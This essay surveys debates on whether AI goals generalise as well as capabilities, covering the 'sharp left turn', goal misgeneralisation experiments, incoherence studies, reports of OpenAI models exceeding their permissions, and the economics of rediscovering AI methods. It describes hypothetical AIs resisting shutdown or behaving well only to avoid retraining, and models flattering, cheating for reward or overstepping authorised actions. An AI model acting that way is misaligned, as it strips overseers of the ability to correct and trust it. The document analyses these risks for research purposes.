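A company that gives a model good goals will still train it further or build a stronger successor by the same methods. Customers will then use the result for jobs that nobody had in mind when testing its behaviour. Researchers disagree about how well the goals will *generalise*, or carry over to situations unlike those in training. Some expect abilities to generalise further than good goals do, and others expect the reverse.

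### Soares and the sharp left turn

Soares illustrates the pessimistic view with a story in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). A company called OpenMind trains an AI in many games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue objectives that the staff describe in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to leave the Minecraft landscape mostly intact. It also learns to answer moral questions as well as any others. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes general enough to master physics, biotechnology and psychology, without having been trained specifically for its most impressive feats. It still estimates risks accurately in the new situation, but it is no longer willing to let people shut it down. Soares calls this change a "sharp left turn".

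He expects it because very different kinds of training all teach a system to think accurately and plan well. These skills depend on a simple logical structure, much as countless facts about sharing out apples depend on arithmetic, so a system that has learned some of them tends to pick up the rest. That structure doesn't determine what the plans are for, and nothing comparable moves a system's goals towards the ones its makers prefer. A good planner will also recognise that being switched off interferes with almost any goal, which gives it a reason to get around whatever habits of obedience it learned earlier.

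*Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* (2026), an essay from the company Goodfire AI, applies Yudkowsky's 2013 point about beliefs and values to trained models. A model that has wrongly learned that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with the digit 2 will discover the error when a program that relies on such an answer fails. A model that has accidentally learned a desire to make people psychologically dependent on it may notice that desire, but whether it tries to remove it depends on its other desires.

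The essay also argues that badly designed training harms a model's values more than its abilities. A model accidentally trained on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records still gains knowledge. But if developers mean to reward sincerity and the graders prefer agreeableness, the model learns to flatter.

This argument is convincing for a system that nobody is correcting any more. While people still supervise a model, they can supply the correction that reality doesn't, as OpenAI is trying to do with Sol. The essay accepts that a model might want to have whatever values its trainers intended, in which case it would correct itself. But somebody would first have to instil that desire, and do so cleanly enough for it to outweigh the model's other desires.

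A weaker step in Soares's argument is the assumption that the ability to think accurately and the tendency to pursue goals relentlessly will arrive at about the same time. A reader of his post pointed out that they might not, even if they have the same logical structure. Matter and energy are equivalent, but the industrial revolution gave people huge amounts of energy without letting them turn it into matter. Similarly, an AI could become a superb scientist long before it began to resist being switched off, and people could use its help in the meantime.

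It is also hard to say what evidence would count against Soares's view. He wrote in advance that an AI's good answers to moral questions wouldn't count, because a system can know the answers without caring about them. He could imagine changing his mind if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he couldn't specify the thresholds. He admitted that people who doubt his view are likely to go on doubting it until it is too late.

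### Millidge on judging and doing

A paper about training with human preferences conjectured in passing that models that predict which answers people will prefer usually generalise better than the models they score. Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) starts from this conjecture. If it is true in general, a system's grasp of which outcomes are good should reach further than its ability to bring them about.

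Millidge gives several reasons to expect this. The judge is often tiny, sometimes a single layer on top of a large model, and it works well even though developers spend little effort on it. Checking a mathematical proof is much easier than finding one. Young children know very well what they want, even in new situations, long before they can arrange to get it. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text in which people discuss what is good and bad, so they learn about values along with everything else. And an AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and avoid it, but an engineer who is unsure how to build something has no equally simple rule to follow.

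The comparison with proofs is the weakest of these. Mathematicians have agreed on what a valid step is, so anyone can check a proof, but nobody has written such rules for good outcomes. The point about text is stronger but, like Steinhardt's similar guess in 2013, it leaves open whether a system will act on the values it has read about. Millidge says he doesn't fully understand how developers get values into the part of a system that acts from trained habit rather than by planning.

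He also mentions that a system that optimises directly against a judge may find any blind spots the judge has, especially if the system is much more powerful than the judge. Suppose the judge wrongly gives top marks to one bad plan in 10,000. A system that considers ten plans will come across such a plan about 0.1 per cent of the time. A system that considers 100,000 plans will almost always find at least one, and if it picks the plan with the highest marks, it may well pick a bad one, even though the judge is no less accurate than before. So even if judging generalises further than doing, a judge that was good enough for one model may not be good enough for its successor.

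### What each side means

Steven Byrnes's review of the dispute, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), shows that the two sides mean different things by “generalising further”. For the optimists, it means that a preference can guide someone's actions on matters far beyond what they know how to do. For example, Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he firmly opposes making one. On this view, if developers can give an AI preferences, they can give it preferences about technologies that nobody has invented yet.

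The pessimists ask whether the preference will last. They imagine an AI that keeps learning on its own for a long time, with each discovery changing its options and the concepts it thinks in. If it wanted to be helpful at the start, it might understand "helpful" very differently by the end. Both sides could be right, because a preference could apply to an enormous range of situations for as long as the AI has it, and the AI could still lose it.

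One optimistic reply Byrnes considers is that people might stay involved at every step and explain what they want as each discovery comes in, which is how most people use language models today. He doesn't expect this to last, because people will eventually build AIs that make discoveries unaided. In January 2025 he thought models could hardly do this at all. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers have since come closer, although most of their methods weren't very original.

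Another possibility is that the AI's good motives survive, and it directs its inventiveness only at the problem someone has set it. An AI working on protein design would look for new ways to design proteins, but not for new ways to satisfy itself. Byrnes considers this neither safe by default nor doomed to fail. A third hope is that engineers will do better than evolution did with humans, because they can supervise an AI and aim directly at the motive they want. Byrnes grants that this might work, but leans towards pessimism because nobody has tried it on a system that keeps changing its own ideas. Developers could also give AIs social and moral drives somewhat like ours and accept whatever the AIs come to want, as each generation of people does with the next.

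Byrnes thinks today's models can't settle the question, because the change that worries the pessimists hasn't happened yet. One reader replied that models improve gradually, so developers can find out what each generation lacks and fix it in the next. Byrnes answered that human brains have stayed roughly the same for 100,000 years, yet in that time people have invented mathematics, nuclear weapons and contraception. An AI could likewise become far more capable between one round of training and the next, when developers might not be checking it. If that growth took months, supervisors would have many chances to notice a change in the AI's motives, but they would have few if it took a weekend.

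### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

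Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. An agent does badly in a new environment because it goes on acting capably while it appears to pursue something other than the goal its trainers rewarded. It differs from an ordinary failure, in which the agent falls into a pit or gets stuck. To make the distinction precise, they ask whether some goal would explain the agent's behaviour better than a mechanism without goals would. If so, they work out which goal is most likely:

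P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose there are only two candidates, "get the coin" and "go right", and both are equally likely at first. In a training level, both goals make a run to the right-hand end very likely, say 90 per cent. Watching the run therefore leaves the odds even, and so does watching a million more. Now put the coin in the middle. If an agent that wants the coin would run past it 5 per cent of the time, and an agent that wants to go right would do so 80 per cent of the time, a single run past the coin makes "go right" 94 per cent likely. (These numbers are invented.)

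Scores alone can hide the mistake. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels and then moved the coin. The agent still got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but this is weak evidence that it was even partly aiming for the coin. A baseline agent got it 55.50 per cent of the time, because a character running through a level often hits the coin by accident. The 3.63-point difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

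Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games. An agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Its trainers had never indicated whether colour or shape mattered. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys, and keys were scarce in training. The agents learned to seek keys for their own sake. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys were useless.

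In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and more variation helped further. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

These experiments show that skill can carry over to a new situation when the intended goal doesn't, as Soares says. But they don't show that an increase in capability causes this failure. The CoinRun agent was no better at the game after the coin moved, and the fault was there from the beginning because its training had never distinguished the two goals. Fixing the fault also depends on knowing what to vary in training. It's easy to think of moving a coin, but a company training a coding agent has to think of all the ways in which finishing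 a job could conflict with respecting the user's wishes, and some of these conflicts will arise only when the agent can do jobs that it couldn't do before.

A language model has an advantage over the agent in the game, which had no idea what a coin was until it was trained, because it can read about goals before it is trained to pursue them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about the principles an AI should follow, between pretraining and the usual training in good conduct. Two models with identical training in good conduct could end up with different values, depending on which principles they had read about. So when the training examples fit more than one goal, what a model has read can determine which one it learns. This helps developers who choose the documents well, but it also means they can infer less about a model's goals from the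 examples alone than it might seem.

### How good do the goals have to be?

In an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Carlsmith takes a position between the two sides. He accepts that the motives of AIs built by current methods may be strange, and that it would be a disaster if a superintelligence pursued slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it could. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions and turn down any chance to escape human control, rather than an AI that people could trust to run the world. He thinks this aim tolerates far more error.

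He compares such an AI to a program that classifies photographs. The program doesn't see as people do, and an altered picture that wouldn't fool a person can fool it, but it can still be reliable enough for ordinary use, including on pictures unlike those in its training. Similarly, an AI's reasons for refusing to seize power don't have to resemble a good person's, as long as it refuses whenever it actually gets the chance. On this view, an AI's goals can differ somewhat from what people intended without causing a catastrophe, provided that it reliably refuses to seize power.

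Carlsmith also complains that people who worry about alignment treat a chatbot's outburst as a sign that the problem is hard, but don't treat the rarity of such outbursts as a sign that it is easier than they feared. He observes that when current models misbehave, it is mostly for reasons a person can understand, such as trying to finish a task or be helpful. He hasn't yet seen a worrying case of a model going rogue to pursue an alien long-term goal, though he thinks that could change quickly.

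OpenAI reports that in a recent experiment, a model rewarded for beneficial traits improved on 44 tests that differed from its training in subject, task and grading, including tests of deception, sycophancy and cheating for reward. OpenAI also tried stories about well-behaved AIs, but these made no overall difference in tests where the model had to act. These results suggest that how far good conduct carries over depends on the method. Neither experiment followed a model as it became much more capable, so they are only indirect evidence on whether control over goals keeps up with capabilities.

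The tolerance that Carlsmith relies on probably shrinks as AIs improve. A classifier that mislabels an occasional picture does little damage, and nobody is searching for the pictures that would make it do more. A capable agent meets more opportunities to exceed its authority, and can do more with each one. Carlsmith himself lists problems that his argument leaves open. An AI might find a harmful plan that its scruples happen not to cover, or behave well only in order to avoid retraining. Its motives might also have to hold up in a dangerous situation on the first attempt, before anyone could test them there. He calls relying on strange but obedient machines that are smarter than people "extremely dangerous", and wants any period of doing so to be short. (He wrote the essay shortly before starting a job at Anthropic.)

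### Do larger models fail at random?

If capable AIs were going to pursue the wrong goals competently, their failures should be consistent, because a system with a fixed wrong goal would keep pushing in the same wrong direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for this by giving models the same problem at least 30 times. They divided each model's error into two parts:

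error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. The share of the error that comes from variance is called the model's *incoherence*. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its results are right on average but vary between attempts.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. In every setting, failures became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. They conclude that future AIs may cause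 something like industrial accidents and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal steadily.

RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), notes that larger models were more consistent in most of the settings, while the Anthropic paper's abstract emphasises the settings where they weren't. He also thinks the paper's definition of incoherence is uninformative. It counts a rock as perfectly coherent, and a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias as highly incoherent. RobertM sees no reason to find that kind of incoherence reassuring.

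A little algebra supports him. In the programming tests, the score for each check that a program must pass is 1 or 0. If a model passes a check with probability p, then

error = 1 − p, variance = p(1 − p), incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

For a single check, incoherence equals the success rate. A model that passes 60 per cent of the time has an incoherence of 0.6, and a better model that passes 90 per cent of the time has an incoherence of 0.9. Part of any link between skill and incoherence on such tasks therefore comes from how incoherence is calculated.

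The finding that longer attempts are less consistent is harder to explain away. Hard problems take longer, so comparing attempts at different problems mixes the effect of length with the effect of difficulty. But Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same problem. The longer ones succeeded about as often but were considerably less consistent.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) argues that the experiments don't determine what to conclude about models' goals. In their summary, Hägele and colleagues contrast incoherence with "systematic misalignment", but a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question may just believe something false. A model can also have a stable goal and behave inconsistently, as a weak chess player who badly wants to win may lose in a different way every time. To learn whether a model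 has a wrong goal, researchers would have to see whether its varied actions tend towards the same end, and they can't learn that from whether it answers test questions correctly.

The practical side of the work is better supported. Combining several attempts made the models' errors more consistent, since random mistakes tend to cancel out. This helps when an agent writes an answer that someone can compare with others, but not much when it deletes a machine, because the first attempt has already done the damage.

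### Does truthfulness rise with size?

Ren and colleagues found that more capable chatbots do better on TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, claims that the direction depends on size. Below a critical size, which differs between families of models, truthfulness falls as other abilities rise, and above it they rise together. Amin compares neighbouring sizes within a family, using TruthfulQA and a test called HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage:

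coupling = change in TruthfulQA score / change in HellaSwag score

For example, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo scored 13.9 points higher on HellaSwag than the 1-billion-parameter version, but both scored 31.1 per cent on TruthfulQA, so OLMo's coupling is zero.

The study covers 63 models in 16 families, but its most striking number, a correlation of −0.989 between the two scores, comes from only the eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Amin estimates the critical size for Pythia at about 3.5 billion parameters, with a margin of error from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, which extends past the largest Pythia model. With a correlation so close to −1 across all eight models, there is also little sign that the trend reversed within the family. The case for a reversal therefore depends mostly on other families, some of which have only three or four members and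 all of which differ in their training.

Amin extends the claim to leading models from 10 laboratories, whose scores on two tests rise together with a correlation of 0.72. But the tests cover programming and graduate-level science, not truthfulness, and most of the scores come from the laboratories themselves. The study also reports that adding a "truth direction" to the activations of a small Pythia model corrected 60 per cent of its misaligned outputs, but it measured how often the output changed. In one example, the model had to finish a sentence that began by supposing that all birds can fly and that penguins are birds. The unaltered model wrote about a trade agreement with Canada. The altered model called the Antarctic a paradise for penguins, which is closer to the subject but no more truthful.

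The title also claims more than the test can show. A small model may avoid a popular myth because it never learned it, while a somewhat larger model that did learn it may repeat it and score lower without lying. The pattern itself is believable, since other researchers had already found that truthfulness scores can fall and then rise with size. The most useful result may be that some families, including Qwen3 and Microsoft's Phi, showed no fall. Amin attributes this mainly to more carefully chosen training data, but acknowledges that other things also changed between generations of Qwen. If Amin is right about the data, developers can influence whether truthfulness keeps up as models grow.

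### A model held back

OpenAI's recent models are a more direct test of whether good conduct keeps up with capabilities, because they do real work. Sol exceeded its permission more often than the less capable GPT-5.5. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after that model also failed to stay reliably within what it was authorised to do in tests.

The two cases are evidence against the idea that models behave better as they become more capable. A more capable model should be better at working out what its user has permitted, but Astra did no better than its predecessors, so that skill is not enough. The cases also fit Mavali and colleagues' finding that agents of nearly equal ability can differ greatly in whether they stick to the task. They also show that people who looked for the fault could see it in time for the company to act.

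They are much weaker evidence for Soares. He predicts that an AI will start to work against its makers once it understands enough, whereas exceeding permission in order to finish an assigned job is the ordinary kind of misbehaviour that Carlsmith describes. If persistence is part of the cause, as OpenAI suspects with Sol, then the company trained both models to keep going and got more persistence than it wanted. That would be a badly chosen reward, like the coin that was always at the end of the level, and changing the training might fix it.

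It is also hard to infer a trend from a company's decision to withhold a model. The model may behave worse than earlier ones, it may be equally careless but able to do more damage, or the company may have raised its standards. Outsiders would need results for successive models on the same test, with the same tool access and similar instructions, to tell these explanations apart.

OpenAI may still correct the fault, and Bloomberg's headline mentioned both the scrapped release and the unveiling of another Astra model. A corrected model would show that control over goals can catch up when a company is willing to wait, but not that it keeps up by itself, since people would have found the problem and worked on it. Passing the same tests wouldn't establish that the fix had changed the model's goals, because a model that had only learned to recognise the tests would pass them too.

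## What independent rediscovery of AI methods implies

OpenAI gained time to work on Astra's conduct by holding the model back, but other developers could still build an equally capable model and release it sooner. How much a careful developer gains by waiting or keeping a method secret depends partly on how soon another team would find the same method independently.

### How often two teams find the same thing

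Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, and Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled nearly 150 cases of this kind, which suggested that a discovery becomes close to inevitable once people have the knowledge it requires. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 cases, most with two discoverers and a couple with nine. When a discovery seems to have had only one discoverer, others may have been close to it and stopped when they learned it had already been made.

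That is hard to check, because people who give up rarely publish anything. The lists also include only discoveries that were duplicated, so they can't show how many were not. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy reviews studies that tried to count both.

| Where researchers looked | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians and natural scientists, 1966 | Projects that somebody else finished first | about 2.5% |
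| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Proteins that more than one team worked out | 2.9% |
| Evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | New technical terms that several papers introduced in the same year | 5.6% |
| US patents, 1998–2014 | Applications that led to a ruling on who invented first | 0.02% |

The protein figure is probably the most reliable. Biologists in that field deposit nearly every finished structure in a shared database before they publish, so the overlap is visible even when one team publishes first. The 1966 figure comes from a survey in which 1.2 per cent of scientists said someone had already beaten them to their current project. Clancy doubles this because he assumes the scientists were, on average, halfway through their projects. He thinks the 5.6 per cent figure is too high because one author may have written several of the papers that introduced a term.

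These are rates of near-simultaneous discovery. To estimate whether anyone would *eventually* find a missed idea, Clancy supposes that each year somebody has a probability p of publishing it. The probability that nobody does so for 20 years is then

(1 − p)²⁰

If p, the chance that someone finds the idea in a given year, is 2 per cent, there is a 67 per cent chance that nobody will have found it after 20 years. That chance falls to 54 per cent if p is 3 per cent, and to 12 per cent if p is 10 per cent.

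The higher rate may be more realistic for ideas whose importance is clear in advance. In the protein database, the most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Proteins that several teams worked out also earned more citations over the next five years (26 versus 17). Clancy concludes that science has plenty of backup for its main lines but not for the details. The ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

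Scientists who are cut off from each other sometimes work on different topics instead of making the same discoveries. This happened when the First World War stopped the two sides from exchanging journals. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans had barely studied. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. In about 1990, he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

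So we shouldn't assume that somebody else would have found any given method anyway. To estimate how long its secret will last, a laboratory should ask how many capable people are already looking for the same thing.

### Common causes and copying

The best-known case of independent rediscovery in AI is backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each of a network's parameters would affect its error. Control engineers used much the same mathematics in the early 1960s. Seppo Linnainmaa described a general version in 1970, and Paul Werbos developed one in his 1974 doctoral thesis. In the mid-1980s, David Parker, Yann LeCun, and the group of David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams each rediscovered it. Most researchers took notice only in 1986, when Rumelhart's group showed what a network could learn this way. Few people had been reading Werbos's thesis, so keeping it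 secret would not have delayed others much.

The later discoveries came much closer together. In late 2014, groups at the University of Toronto, Google and Stanford, and a joint group from Baidu and the University of California, Los Angeles, produced very similar programs for describing photographs. Each connected a network that analyses an image to one that writes a sentence. You could object that these groups weren't independent, since they cited many of the same papers and probably had some of the same teachers a generation or two back.

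The effect of secrecy depends on whether the groups shared influences or copied one another. If Google had kept its captioning program secret, the other three groups would still have had the papers and training that led them to theirs. Such shared influences make rediscovery more likely. But if one group had copied its design from another, secrecy would have prevented that.

### Did DeepSeek find it or copy it?

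The distinction became important in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1. OpenAI had previewed its own, o1, only four months earlier. Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, said that DeepSeek had "independently found" some of the core ideas behind o1.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, gave a different account at about the same time. He said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had used *distillation*, training one model on another's outputs. Sacks didn't describe the evidence, and OpenAI also declined to give details (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*). OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning from users, but o1 still wrote its answers step by step, and those answers might have been enough to help train a rival.

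Chen and Sacks could both be right. DeepSeek might have worked out the training method for itself and also used some of OpenAI's text.

DeepSeek responded when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 that September. The company told the referees that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek said R1 had learned mainly through rewards for correct answers, without human examples of reasoning. But it acknowledged that it had trained the underlying model on text from the web, which contains plenty of text generated by other companies' AI.

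This answers the accusation about reasoning examples but doesn't establish that DeepSeek used nothing from OpenAI to build R1, and DeepSeek didn't publish its training data. One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, said he couldn't be completely sure. He put more weight on other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work, which suggested that the method worked well enough without OpenAI's examples. Those attempts are evidence that DeepSeek didn't need to copy, but it could still have done so. The laboratories also had DeepSeek's paper to work from.

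Even without copying, DeepSeek had a large hint from o1, because anyone who used it could see that a model could be made to reason through hard problems and that finding out how was worth the money. Selling a product reveals that a working method exists, even if the company keeps the method itself secret.

### A method that nobody reproduced

Some methods do stay lost for a long time. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that learned new rules of thumb, including rules for finding better rules. It reportedly designed good circuits and beat human players to become a wargame champion. Lenat published papers on the program but had not released its code by 2009.

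The LessWrong post *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) complained that apparently nobody had confirmed Lenat's results, and proposed writing an open version of his program, Eurisko. A programmer who then looked through Lenat's most detailed papers couldn't tell how the program's main loop worked, and concluded that rebuilding it would take a lot of invention. Yudkowsky commented that he was glad the code was unpublished. He considered Eurisko a first step towards AI that modifies itself in ways nobody understands, and thought that recreating it would not help humanity.

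Another reader in the same discussion thought secrecy was a poor defence, because it might leave careful researchers knowing less than a reckless one who worked out the method alone.

In October 2013 someone posted an attempt to match the wargame win using publicly known techniques. This differs from recovering Lenat's method, since a program can win the same game in another way, but it may be more relevant. If a laboratory withholds a method because of what it can do, the secrecy stops being useful once anyone achieves the same result by any method.

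Eurisko also fits Clancy's pattern. By 2009 most of the field was working on other things, so few people were left to rediscover it. Its code would have been much easier to keep secret than the training method behind o1, which several rich companies wanted.

### How long a lead lasts

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough idea of how long a leading company stays ahead. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one index of capability. On that index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

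Other measurements put the gap at up to twice that. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Part of the difference may come from which tests were used. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two.

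The gap also varies by skill, though not in a consistent direction. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as a closed model from six months earlier. In cybersecurity, it matched a closed model from four months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the next version, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, a larger gap than Epoch's average for general ability.

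A lead of only four to eight months doesn't measure how quickly followers rediscover methods independently, because they can also read published papers, hire people from the leading companies and train on other models' outputs. A company may also have a better model that it hasn't released, which would make its true lead longer. And a follower may lag because it lacks the chips to use a method it already knows.

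### What secrecy buys

A simple calculation shows what the delay is worth. Suppose a company finds a way to make its models much more capable. It keeps the method secret because it doesn't yet know how to control the goals of the system it would produce. Four other teams are looking for the same method, and each has a constant chance of finding it, at a rate r of 0.5 a year. One such team would take 2 years on average. If n teams search independently, their rates add up, so the average time until the first one succeeds is

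1 / (n × r) = 1 / (4 × 0.5) = 0.5 years

Meanwhile, one team is looking for the goal-control method, also at a rate of 0.5 a year, so it takes 2 years on average. Its chance of finishing before all four other teams is 0.5 / (0.5 + 2), or 20 per cent.

If the company had published its method immediately, the other teams would have had the capability without the goal control for 2 years on average. Secrecy reduces this to 1.6 years, assuming everybody adopts the goal-control method as soon as it exists. The reduction is about five months, slightly less than the full six-month delay, because the goal-control team sometimes finishes before the delay ends, and the remaining delay then makes no difference.

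All these numbers are invented, and the answer changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Change to the assumptions | Average wait for the capability method | Chance that goal control comes first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 20% |
| A product reveals that the method exists, which doubles the four teams' rates | 3 months | 11% |
| One of the four teams switches to goal control | 8 months | 40% |
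| The four teams always succeed at the same moment | 2 years | 50% |
| The method is equally likely to be easy (0.9 a year for each of the four) or hard (0.1) | 17 months | 34% |

The last case has the same average rate as the original but a much longer average wait, because the four teams would take two and a half years to find a hard method. A laboratory that doesn't know how hard its method was to find should therefore expect a longer delay than it would calculate from the average rate.

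If four teams each have a discovery rate of 0.5 a year, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one finds the method within a year. That is far above the rates in Clancy's review, where even the 10 per cent he uses for an important idea implies a wait of about ten years. The calculation is realistic only for a method that several well-funded teams are looking for, such as the one behind o1.

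Withholding a method that others are looking for generally only delays its rediscovery, but the delay may be valuable. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers could test dozens of remedies for known faults in a few days, and could do a great deal in six months. But six months would barely be enough time to begin developing the complete theory that Yudkowsky wanted in 2013.

Goal control is slower in this calculation only because fewer teams are working on it, and swapping the numbers of teams would reverse the result. The example isn't evidence that alignment research is slower. It assumes a shortage of researchers, which laboratories and funders can change.

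### The same model on both sides

Rediscovery may also be speeding up now that researchers can give a problem to an AI model. In July 2026 two papers proved the same result about a kind of quantum encryption that stops an eavesdropper from splitting a message into two readable copies. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, wrote one. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, professors at two campuses of the University of California, wrote the other. They submitted their papers 3 hours and 18 minutes apart, as Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports, and both papers credited the core ideas to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. (Ultra is a version of Sol that runs several agents at once.)

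The two teams hadn't copied each other. Ragavan had the model work in two-hour stretches and redirected it when necessary, while Ananth and Sahai ran it inside a system designed to propose and criticise solutions. But Ragavan and Sahai had heard the same talk about the problem earlier that month. The first construction the model proposed to Ananth and Sahai was also essentially one that another group had published earlier in the year without proving the stronger security. So the two teams shared a question, a body of research and the model that supplied the main ideas.

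Scientists who use the same model are more like one team than two, so their reaching the same result is not strong evidence that two separate minds would have reached it. They may all fail if the model can't solve the problem, and all succeed in the same week if it can. This is close to the case in the table where the four teams always succeed at the same moment.

Shared models don't make secrets safer, though, because a new model can also raise everyone's rate of discovery at once. Ragavan had tried this problem without success a couple of years earlier. In 2026 he had a proof about two weeks after starting again. Ananth had been expecting that somebody else might get there, since "everybody has access to it". (Neither paper had passed peer review at the time of the report.)

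An AI laboratory may achieve little by withholding a method if it sells a model that can work the method out. Agents that run on the same model can also settle on the same solution, as Chen and colleagues' agents did with sycophancy. They might quickly rediscover a method that resembles earlier work but all miss one that doesn't.

### One careful builder among several

The speakers at MIRI's 2013 meeting disagreed about what a careful group could do when others were working on the same problem, though they didn't discuss rediscovery by name. Karnofsky thought Friendly AI was too hard for a small nonprofit team and needed to become an academic field like string theory. Yudkowsky was unconvinced because he couldn't picture a world where everyone knew how to build a friendly AI but nobody had known how to build an AGI five years earlier.

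Muehlhauser then asked whether people could safely do the work in public. In MIRI's transcript, he says that others could use knowledge about Friendly AI to build an AGI, "and somebody will do that". This follows from Yudkowsky's estimate that 90 per cent of the work would go into building the rest of the system properly. If that estimate is right, publishing a goal-control method would also give other teams most of a capability method.

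That worry applies to some current methods more than others. Documents about well-behaved AIs, like the ones Tice and colleagues used, don't help anyone build a stronger model. But training on human preferences made InstructGPT far more useful as well as more obedient, which gave other companies a commercial reason to adopt it.

Karnofsky was more hopeful about other builders. He expected people to become serious and cooperate once they recognised a technology as dangerous, and he wanted someone to look for historical examples. Yudkowsky gave the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who had to win over a reluctant Enrico Fermi and then get Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt before anyone in government took the nuclear chain reaction seriously. Yudkowsky doubted that such a letter would work today. Amodei disagreed, noting that the Obama administration had taken the geneticist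 George Church very seriously.

Recognising that a technology is dangerous can start a race as easily as it can produce restraint, so Szilard's story isn't reassuring even if a letter would still work. The American government responded to his letter by building the bomb, partly for fear that Germany would build one first.

By 2021 Yudkowsky spoke of a gap of three months to two years between the first group to build an AGI and the next. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones falls within that range, though nobody can tell whether the lag would be similar for AGI. In any case, a careful builder can't safely plan on being the only group to have AGI.

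Restraint is still useful. A company that doesn't release an unreliable model avoids the harm that model would have done, whatever its competitors do. How much restraint slows the race depends on the number of competitors. With the same invented rates as before, five teams take an average of 4.8 months to find the capability method. If one drops out, the average rises to 6 months, only five weeks longer. But if two teams remain and one of them drops out, the average rises from one year to two. Each team that stops adds more delay than the one before, so restraint slows the race much more when several companies agree to it.

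The number of teams seems to be growing. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and noted that more and more Chinese companies were producing models near the top of the open-weight rankings.

### Do people rediscover alignment methods too?

Sparse autoencoders, the networks that Wang and colleagues used to find GPT-4o's "toxic persona", are one example. In September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues showed that the technique could find understandable features inside small language models. About three weeks later Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which reported much the same result in more detail. As with image captioning, the two groups had common influences. Both built on recent work about how networks store many concepts in a limited space, and other researchers had published early results with sparse autoencoders the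 year before.

So researchers can duplicate one another's work on alignment, at least when they have the same tools and think a problem is important. But this is a single well-known case, with the same weakness as the old lists of inventions, and no one has counted how often it happens across the field. Sparse autoencoders also only help people see what a model is doing. Fewer people might look for a method of giving a model a lasting goal, especially if customers couldn't tell whether it had worked.

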